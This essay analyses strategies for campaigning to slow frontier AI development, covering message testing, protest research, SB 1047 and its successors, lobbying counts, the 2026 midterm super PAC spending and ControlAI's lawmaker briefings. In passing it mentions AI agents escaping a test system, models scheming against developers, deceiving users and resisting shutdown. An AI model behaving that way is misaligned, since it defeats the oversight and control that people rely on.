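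Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge a counterexample to the first reason. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was frightening and influential. They reply that many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war did not feel abstract. If that is right, extinction messages could become more effective as AI systems cause more serious incidents, and a test from 2025 could already be out of date.

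Warnings about extinction can also attract large numbers of people, even if they persuade only a small share of readers. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, a petition from a campaign group that works mainly on extinction risk, has more than 200,000 signatures by the group's own count. A message that persuades one reader in a hundred would need 20 million readers to get that many, which is feasible online. The people it persuades may be more committed. More importantly, they want to stop dangerous AI development, whereas someone who signs because of job losses might be satisfied by retraining grants.

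The choice therefore depends on how much of the action inspired by other messages would go towards slowing frontier development. If Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the action people take, messages about environmental harm produce about seven times as much action as messages about extinction. Campaigners who want a slowdown should then lead with the environment only if more than about one-seventh of that action supports one. For job losses, the threshold is about a quarter. Nobody has measured the actual shares. A petition about water use might do almost nothing to slow development, while a demand for safety approval before companies can replace workers with a new model might do a lot.

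Campaigners can warn about both existential risk and immediate harms from AI. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

A third approach is to ask who should decide how AI is developed. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, argued in AI Now's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI gives technology companies new kinds of power beyond money. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, 42 percent of people believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent believed they did. Democratic control is also more directly connected to the pace of development than jobs are, since a public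 that can decide whether a company trains its next model can decide to wait. But neither test included democratic control as a theme, so its supporters are relying on plausibility. The closest theme in the American test was inequality, which did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34.

### What protests have achieved

Protests make public concern visible to politicians. Their effect is hard to measure because people protest most where a cause is already popular. One way to address this is to compare counties where unexpected rain kept some people at home with counties that stayed dry. Which counties get rain is more or less a matter of chance, so if later votes differ between the two groups, the protests are a likely reason.

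Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do political protests matter?*, used this method on the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009. Where it rained, the Republicans later received fewer votes. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none of them produced a cumulative effect as large. Dickens (2025), in *Do protests work?*, reviewed this study and four others that used weather. The table shows their main results, along with a French study that he did not cover, Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*

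| Protests | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain cost the Republicans votes equal to about 1 percent of the population | The protests seem to have raised turnout, not changed minds |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending was 0.9 points higher years later where it stayed dry | The result is clear only for people who were under 20 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' share of the vote rose by about 2.5 points | Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a more complicated measure |
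| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | The Democrats' share rose by 2.7 points | Weather before the protests began predicted much the same thing |
| Violent protests, 1960s | The Democrats' share fell by 5.6 points among white voters | It says nothing about peaceful protest |
| Rallies against Jean-Marie Le Pen, France, 2002 | Larger rallies reduced his vote | They opposed a candidate in an election already under way |

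Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed its own check. He combined the studies of the other three peaceful American protests and found an average gain of 1.6 percentage points, mostly in votes. He then assumed that for each study there was an unpublished one that found no effect, which halved the gain to 0.8 points. He is 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts. He had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI development, and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

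Gethin and Pons (2024) reported less encouraging results in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. They compared opinion, voting intentions and legislation before and after 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment. The protests set off a lot of online activity but otherwise had minimal effects. The exception was Black Lives Matter, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Protests generally caused no backlash unless they turned violent.

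The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a shift of about a percentage point is a minimal change in public opinion but can decide a close election. Both reviews also cover large nationwide protests, so their results may not apply to a few hundred marchers with an unfamiliar demand. The evidence that protests affect policy is weaker still. Dickens agreed with an earlier review by Social Change Lab, which had only low confidence that protest movements can influence policy.

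The climate movement is a closer comparison, because it too tries to prevent a future danger by restricting a profitable industry. Researchers at Yale reviewed 50 recent studies and found that protests tend to move press coverage and public opinion towards the cause, according to the environmental news site Grist. They found no apparent backlash, even when the protests were disruptive.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial that used 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. In the preliminary results, the 2,573 people who each read one article were about 13 points more likely to name the environment as a top national problem than the 649 who read none. Their support for three environmental policies was about 3 points higher, but they were about 5 points less likely to see themselves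 as environmentalists and no more willing to act. The 13-point gain probably fades quickly, since the readers had the environment in mind from the article they had just read.

Disruptive protests by one group may raise support for a more moderate one. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent of the British public after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has reason to pick favourable studies, though this result appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. Protesters against risky AI development who blocked roads might similarly make an ordinary safety bill look reasonable.

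### Protests against AI

Protest against AI is tiny compared with any of these movements. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025), a site about activism, that resistance to AI remained local and concerned specific harms, such as a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Eight months later, in February 2026, around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI risks.

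Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and he hopes that a serious AI accident could one day bring a million people to Westminster. Without an accident, growing from 300 people to a million at that rate would take almost seven years. A commenter on his post disputed the rate, saying that half the marchers had come with another group, Pull the Plug, which focuses on the existing harms of AI. Counting only people who wanted a pause, the commenter put attendance at four protests over about two years at 20, 20, 40 and 150. Those figures show growth, but they are too few and too uneven to establish a doubling time.

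The march probably changed few votes. In the Tea Party study, each protester added about 12.6 Republican votes. If 300 marchers in London had been equally effective, they would have influenced about 3,800 votes, or about six per British constituency.

PauseAI UK has had more visible results from appealing to politicians and the press. In August 2025 it published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Time reported that the company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller notes the timing but doesn't claim that the letter led to the access, which Google may have planned anyway. Early access lets the institute check a model, but it slows development only if the institute finds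 something that makes the company wait.

Opponents of data centres often have more success than campaigns to slow AI development. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures was enough to stop a proposed site. ControlAI has collected more than a hundred times as many signatures but has not stopped a training run. The difference probably depends on who makes the decision as well as on the message. Local officials answer to a few thousand voters and can reject a planning application, while no official has the same power over a training run.

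### Stigma without a law

Public disapproval can also slow AI development without legislation. If enough people consider frontier development reckless, graduates may be embarrassed to tell their parents they work on it. Pension funds may avoid the shares because their members complain. Customers may cancel subscriptions, and a company may postpone a release for fear of being reported as the one that took the risk. Each effect is small, and none requires a majority of the public to disapprove. Some campaigners consider stigma faster and stronger than regulation, because it begins to work as soon as people disapprove.

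There are early signs of consumer resistance. IPPR, a British think tank, warned in April 2026 of a growing anti-AI coalition that included QuitGPT, a movement to boycott ChatGPT, and campaigns on copyright and children's safety. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42 percent deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). A company can address those concerns with better privacy settings without slowing down training.

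Stigma might have more effect on recruitment, because relatively few people can do frontier research and many of them have other options. Companies would have to pay more to attract the same people, though current salaries may already be high enough to make up for a good deal of embarrassment. Stigma also drives away the most conscientious people first. If 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave because they fear a catastrophe, the company may slow down somewhat, but it also loses the people most likely to object to a dangerous training run.

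Customers and employees can most easily punish the companies they know. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses has less to fear from a boycott, and one in another country may hardly notice disapproval in Britain. Stigma that fell only on the most visible American companies could therefore shift the lead to other developers without slowing AI development overall. Stigma can also fall on the campaigners instead, as when the British readers became less willing to call themselves environmentalists after reading about them.

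### Polarisation, false alarms and the wrong demands

A public campaign could make a concern that both parties share partisan. The AP-NORC poll already shows a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast, and Trump opposes slowing down. Republicans may come to reject a slowdown if they hear the demand mainly from Bernie Sanders. But similar shares of both parties want AI kept under human control, and neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. Campaigners can make use of this while it lasts by recruiting similar numbers of Republican and Democratic speakers.

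*UK AI Compass*, a 2026 survey report from a consultancy, found that British voters who had left the governing Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Those who no longer trusted anyone in power tended towards Reform UK, on the right, and those who still thought the system could work tended towards the Greens. This is a correlation, and these voters may distrust Labour and AI for the same reasons. But it suggests that anger about AI isn't necessarily left-wing.

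False alarms could make people stop listening, and a campaigner loses more trust the more confident his prediction was. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a campaigner is right about AI, and that there is no danger if he is wrong. If the campaigner gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe this year and nothing happens, the listener should still think there is a 44 percent chance that he is right. If he gave a 90 percent chance, this falls to 9 percent. Campaigners can therefore give many warnings without losing much credibility, provided that they don't exaggerate. Real listeners may lose trust faster than this calculation suggests.

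By late 2025, after three years of warnings about AI, the evidence of public fatigue was mixed. Concern about AI escaping human control held steady at around 60 percent in several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, but other polls suggested that concern about harms from AI had declined. There was also no strong evidence that the warnings had made more people worry about extinction.

A more serious worry is that a successful campaign leads the public to demand something that doesn't slow dangerous AI. In 2025 local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned American data-centre construction. Some of those delays may have slowed the growth of compute, but a developer can often build in another county. People worried about their jobs may want limits on how employers use AI, which would leave companies free to train more powerful models and use them internally.

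Supporters of broad campaigns reply that a narrow law can be broadened later. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful material on social media, helped lead to the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, which few people had in mind at the start. This is a precedent, but the act became law almost six years after her death, and regulating what a product shows to children is very different from regulating whether a company may build it. PauseAI's solution is to put its demand in its name. It talks about unemployment and autonomous weapons as well as extinction, but anyone who joins has at least heard that it wants a pause.

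### Governments that are only half alert

The last objection is that raising the alarm could make governments speed up. A government that ignores advanced AI will not invest heavily in it, ordinary worries about jobs and children may slow the industry, and a government that fully understands the danger may stop. The risk is a government that has learned that superintelligence could give its owner overwhelming power but does not really believe that the owner might lose control. Such a government would see China as the threat and trying to build superintelligence first as the obvious response.

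Grace's mixed game shows how this could happen. With ten units to win and ten to lose in a disaster, joint restraint was possible only above a 45 percent chance of disaster, so a government that puts the chance at 60 percent can agree to it. If a campaign convinces that government that winning is worth 30 units, without changing its view of the danger, the threshold rises to 72.5 percent and the government races. If the campaign also convinces it that it would lose 30 units in a disaster, the threshold is only about 48 percent, and restraint is possible again. A government that valued winning at less than the one unit it must spend to build would not race in the first place.

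Recognizing that a technology is dangerous does not always lead people to slow its development. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took the risk of losing control of AI seriously but still urged the United States to stay ahead of China. After the Second World War, American officials understood how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but their plan for international control failed, and an arms race followed. Trump has cited China to justify opposing a slowdown in AI. The public seems less eager to race. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of American adults said competing with China should be a highly important part of AI policy.

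This argument was a better reason for silence in 2022 than it is now, because the American and Chinese governments already know that AI is a source of power. If campaigners stay quiet, officials will keep hearing from companies and generals about the power AI offers, and will hear less about the danger. The argument does count against some messages. A campaign that calls superintelligence the ultimate weapon to get officials' attention makes them want it before it makes them fear it. One that explains how OpenAI's own agents escaped from their test system in July makes them fear the technology itself, because no foreign enemy was involved and a faster American programme would not have prevented the escape.

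## Whether policy can succeed without public support

If raising the alarm can make a government speed up, advocates may prefer to talk only to the officials who write the rules. Many people in think tanks and policy research favour this approach, and Stein-Perlman leaned the same way, remarking that technocrats could largely suffice. They argue that officials can judge a proposal on its merits when few people are watching, whereas a mass campaign gives opponents a reason to organise and reduces a complicated policy to a slogan, which then becomes a crude law. On this view, a movement is worth building only when organised opponents already exist and only large numbers of supporters can defeat them.

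PauseAI and other protest groups think policy can't succeed without public support. Slowing AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, and those companies can always hire more lobbyists than their critics. The groups argue that politicians will therefore impose that cost only if they expect voters to punish them for refusing. They don't think their demand has to be precise, because legislators can work out the details.

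If the quiet approach works, we should expect the strictest rules to come before the public takes an interest, and a public fight to stall them or make them cruder. If the campaigners are right, quiet work should produce only rules that the industry can easily accept.

### How postcards led to the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, won one of the clearest victories for a public campaign in recent British politics. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, describes the campaign in detail. Childs helped run it, so he has a reason to present it favorably, but the minister who announced the resulting law also publicly credited the group.

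Specialists came up with the idea. In late 2004 Bryony Worthington, who tracked emissions for the group, saw that Britain's emissions had stopped falling while the government kept publishing strategies to cut them. She wanted a law that limited total emissions along the way, instead of a distant target that ministers could miss without consequence. Her colleague Martyn Williams wrote a two-page draft bill, and in April 2005 three prominent MPs, one from each main party, introduced it in Parliament. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the need for a new law.

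Friends of the Earth then launched the Big Ask, a campaign to get people to write to their MPs. About 200 postcards seemed to be enough to persuade an MP to sign a parliamentary motion supporting the bill. By November 2006 some 130,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the population, had contacted their MPs. That was almost exactly 200 for each of the 646 MPs, 412 of whom had signed. The campaign needed a couple of hundred people in each constituency to act, whether or not climate change was a top concern for most voters.

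The postcards might have achieved little without competition between the parties. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, took up the environment to improve his party's image. That month Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and advised them to mobilise the public to make it politically easier for the government to act. On September 1, 2006, Cameron endorsed the bill. David Miliband, then environment secretary, said privately that Labour could not be the only party against it, and he promised legislation within six weeks. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) quotes Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, who thinks Miliband could win Brown over to binding targets only because Cameron was so enthusiastic. In October 2008 MPs approved the act with no more than five votes against.

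The act was also unusually easy to vote for. It set an emissions target for 2050 and a series of five-year limits, but left later governments to decide how to meet them, so nobody paid anything on the day it passed. Friends of the Earth avoided saying how Britain should cut its emissions, and did not even rule out nuclear power. Earlier measures with immediate costs had met strong opposition. Businesses fought hard to weaken a levy on their energy use in 1999, and a year later hauliers and farmers protesting about fuel prices brought the country close to a standstill. A pause in AI training would resemble the levy more than the act, because identifiable companies would start losing money at once.

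Campaigners in other European countries had less success with the same idea. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a climate bill, but the fossil fuel lobby opposed it and the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. Even in Britain the consensus eventually broke, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

### What made Asilomar possible

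Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, is the best-known case of experts restraining their own technology. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. They could not enforce this request, and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, issued its version of the rules in 1976. Members of Congress proposed legal controls during the 1970s, but none became law.

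Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, collected explanations for this success from participants and historians:

- The field was small, and its leading scientists had proposed the halt themselves, at a cost to their own research.
- Few companies were involved yet.
- The NIH could refuse money to anyone who ignored its rules.
- The halt was temporary and covered only some kinds of experiment.
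- On the last night of the conference a law professor explained what scientists might owe if their work hurt somebody. The talk scared the audience, who agreed on recommendations the next day.

The public had more influence than this list suggests. Many of the scientists regulated themselves because they feared Congress would do it if they didn't. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st Asilomar Moment* (2015) recounts. Cambridge paused the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. This is some evidence against the fear that an alarmed public will insist on crude rules.

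Asilomar also doesn't show whether experts would accept a large sacrifice, because the experiments turned out to be safe and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Grace thinks it is unclear whether the scientists would have halted much of their field if the danger had looked moderate but uncertain, since many of them badly wanted to continue and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

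Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the scientists at the 1975 conference had settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed, and that a similar conference would fail on issues where people had money or deeply held values at stake. He also noted that most of the researchers worked for public institutions, which let them meet and speak up. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* contrasts them with AI researchers, most of whom work for private companies. No funding agency can cut off OpenAI as the NIH could cut off a biologist. A government that controlled the supply of chips could do something similar, but only if it had the political will.

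### The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 had the support of experts, celebrities and, in some polls, most Californians, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have made them liable if they were careless and a catastrophe followed. Polls for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, although a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which worded its question differently, found more people against it than for it. More than 125 actors, musicians and other entertainers signed a letter in support (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley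 opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

Wiener tried to compromise. In August he took industry advice and dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, Bustamante reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override needed two-thirds of the members of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for that, but the Assembly vote was six short.

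Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. He thought this could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection probably doesn't fully explain the veto, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that also uses the amount of computation to decide which models it covers.

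SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The industry campaigned to kill it, as Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* noted, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to SB 53.

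Advocates of quiet work can fairly count both laws as successes. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed a panel of academics whose recommendations helped shape SB 53, and no mass movement was demanding either law. But both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Governors removed the provisions that could have delayed a model, and Newsom lost no obvious support among voters for doing so.

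### Who gets to see the minister

Quiet persuasion works best if officials hear the case before its opponents have organised, and in Britain the opponents already have. lgonza and a co-author examined government records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found that the AI industry and its supporters had at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry had roughly nine meetings for every one that anyone else had. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined.

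Members of Torchbearer Community compiled these figures, and they are not neutral. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the group, the two organisations work together, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The members acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers, with whom it had more than 160 meetings. Ministers also have legitimate reasons to meet an important industry, and meeting companies does not mean giving them what they want. But the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with advisers, so the industry's real total is higher. Even allowing generously for bias, a minister who relied on these meetings would hear far more about the benefits of AI than about reasons to slow it down.

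### Money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry also spent heavily on US elections, and it was divided. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, and Amodei personally ($1 million) |
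| Known money | About $100 million at launch, just over $20 million left in November | About $15 million spent on its largest race, with no comparable total for funds raised |
| Largest fight | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | The same $15 million, in support of Bores |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's gift. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

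More than a quarter of the $79 million went on one Democratic primary in New York City. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost in June, even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of AI safety policy. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

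The industry then became cautious. Days before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter. The most its allies spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

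Win rates are a poor measure of what the spending achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that the crypto industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI super PACs also put much of their money into safe seats. The losses don't prove that voters were rejecting AI money either, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, including most of those whom either network backed. But politicians had feared that opposing the industry would end their careers, and that fear is harder to justify after November.

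### What the election changed

Voters had their most direct effect on data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's warning to investors that temporary moratoria might affect about 45 percent of planned new US capacity. Moratoria on that scale could slow the growth of compute more than any federal law has, unless developers build elsewhere.

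Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to the congressional results. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests, but he thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's view fits better with the exit polls, in which far more voters chose the economy or democracy than AI as the top issue.

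The Democrats won, but they may not agree on an AI policy. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026) expect the party to divide because very different kinds of Democrats won. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

Advocates also disagree about how to use the opportunity. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised them to prepare for the period right after the midterms and pass something before the next primaries. One option is a deal with the industry's allies, in which Congress would adopt some federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against this because the deal would need exceptions, for example for child safety, and each exception that won over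 Democrats would lose Republicans. It adds that the deal would betray people who oppose AI because of jobs, children or data centres, whom safety advocates will need as allies again. This last argument is persuasive if many more political fights lie ahead, but someone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two has less reason to preserve those alliances.

### A president who opposes slowing down

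Any federal law also has to get past President Trump. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September, he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think this will hurt him, and cite a poll in which 17 percent of his own voters considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But Trump cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. He has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, which Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describes as a challenge to voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

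The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. This is possible for a popular, limited measure. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Forty Republicans seem much less likely to defy their president to halt training runs.

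The Trump administration has restrained AI companies when officials saw a specific danger. The June export order against Anthropic required neither a new law nor a public campaign. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on incident reporting. These steps support the case for talking to officials, but they also show its limits, because the same officials can drop such measures just as quietly.

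### The bill Anthropic circulated

A draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress illustrates another danger of working out of public view. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. The draft would have overridden some state laws and required no licence for outside evaluators. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

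The court test is the most serious weakness. A regulator can seldom show that a catastrophe is imminent before anyone has used a model, and by the time it has the evidence, the model may have been released or stolen. Under this rule the government would bear the burden of proof, whereas a licensing system would make the company show that its model was safe.

Anthropic has expertise that legislators lack, and a bill that a leading developer supports has a better chance of passing. The company also asked for more regulation than many of its competitors want. But a company that helps write the rules for its own products will tend to choose rules it can meet. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The change came because outsiders had read the draft, and it did not require a mass movement. A few dozen well-informed critics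 may have been enough.

### What can pass without broad support

The cases suggest that a policy needs more public support the more it costs companies and the longer officials have to keep up the pressure.

| Measure | Without broad public support | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Possible | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
| Withdrawal of a particular model for a few weeks | Possible if the executive wants it | The export order of June 2026 |
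| A short halt that researchers impose on themselves | Possible in a small field with little money at stake | Recombinant DNA in 1974 |
| Liability or shutdown duties that the industry opposes | Unlikely | SB 1047 |
| Local limits on data centres | Unlikely, but a local majority is enough | The 2026 ballot measures |
| A national pause, or a licence for each large training run | Very unlikely | No country has done this for AI |

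SB 1047 is only one case, and a different governor might have signed it. California gets a new governor in January and could soon provide another test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that proposals from November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

Public support has not been enough by itself either. Large majorities think AI is moving too fast, but their support has not produced a federal law to slow it, saved SB 1047 or changed the president's mind. The Big Ask campaign had public support, but it also had a finished bill, voters who wrote to their own MPs, and an opposition leader who made the government afraid of looking worse than its rivals. American campaigners now have several bills and many worried voters. The two parties are not yet competing to be tougher on AI, but in polls neither has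 a clear lead in public trust on the issue, so both could gain from trying before the 2028 election.

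## Briefing legislators

Instead of rousing voters, a campaign can go and talk to the people who write the laws. ControlAI, the group behind the petition with 200,000 signatures, has done this in Britain since late 2024, and it has published far more about its methods than lobbyists usually do. It works in five steps:

1. Staff email lawmakers who have never heard of the group, and keep emailing those who don't answer. Salespeople call this cold outreach.
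2. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting get a briefing on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
3. The staff ask them to sign a short statement.
4. ControlAI publicises their support, and some signatories speak or write about the subject themselves.
5. Some go on to table amendments, introduce bills or call debates.

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says specialised AI is useful but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It does not call for a pause or a ban, so someone could sign it and want nothing stricter than California's SB 53.

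### What happens in a briefing

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first few months of ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, which García Martínez leads. She began by looking for those with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to the rest, and more of them accepted a briefing than she had expected. MPs usually have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to read about AI, so a free 45-minute explanation is useful to them. Several told her that they mostly heard from technology companies about the benefits of AI.

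She opens by handing the lawmaker the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. If she said on her own authority that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. When the lawmaker asks why people who build AI are afraid of it, she explains that engineers train an AI system on data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and that they can learn little about how it works by looking inside it. Companies are nevertheless giving these systems more freedom to act on their own. As evidence that control can fail, she cites experiments in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found frontier models scheming against their developers.

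The rest of the briefing is about what to do. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and regulators demand similar proof for drugs and aircraft. She asks why AI should be different. She brings a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI's help, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep.

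García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the people she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, typically from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that it was only good for chicken recipes. Many were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, it hasn't been programmed to. Some assumed that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project because that was the board's job.

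A common objection was that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replied that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to that objection, but sincere experts can still be wrong, and a lawmaker who hears only this briefing won't hear from the experts who disagree with those it cites.

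### Keeping the word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. The group kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed. She concluded that campaigners should make small changes in response to a little feedback, but need much more feedback before changing their central message.

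The prediction was clearly wrong, but the result doesn't show that the word "extinction" helped, because a milder statement might have collected more names. The wording also makes signing easier than it sounds. It says that other people have warned of extinction, so signatories don't have to say they agree. Keeping the word does prevent ministers from mistaking the signatures for general unease about technology.

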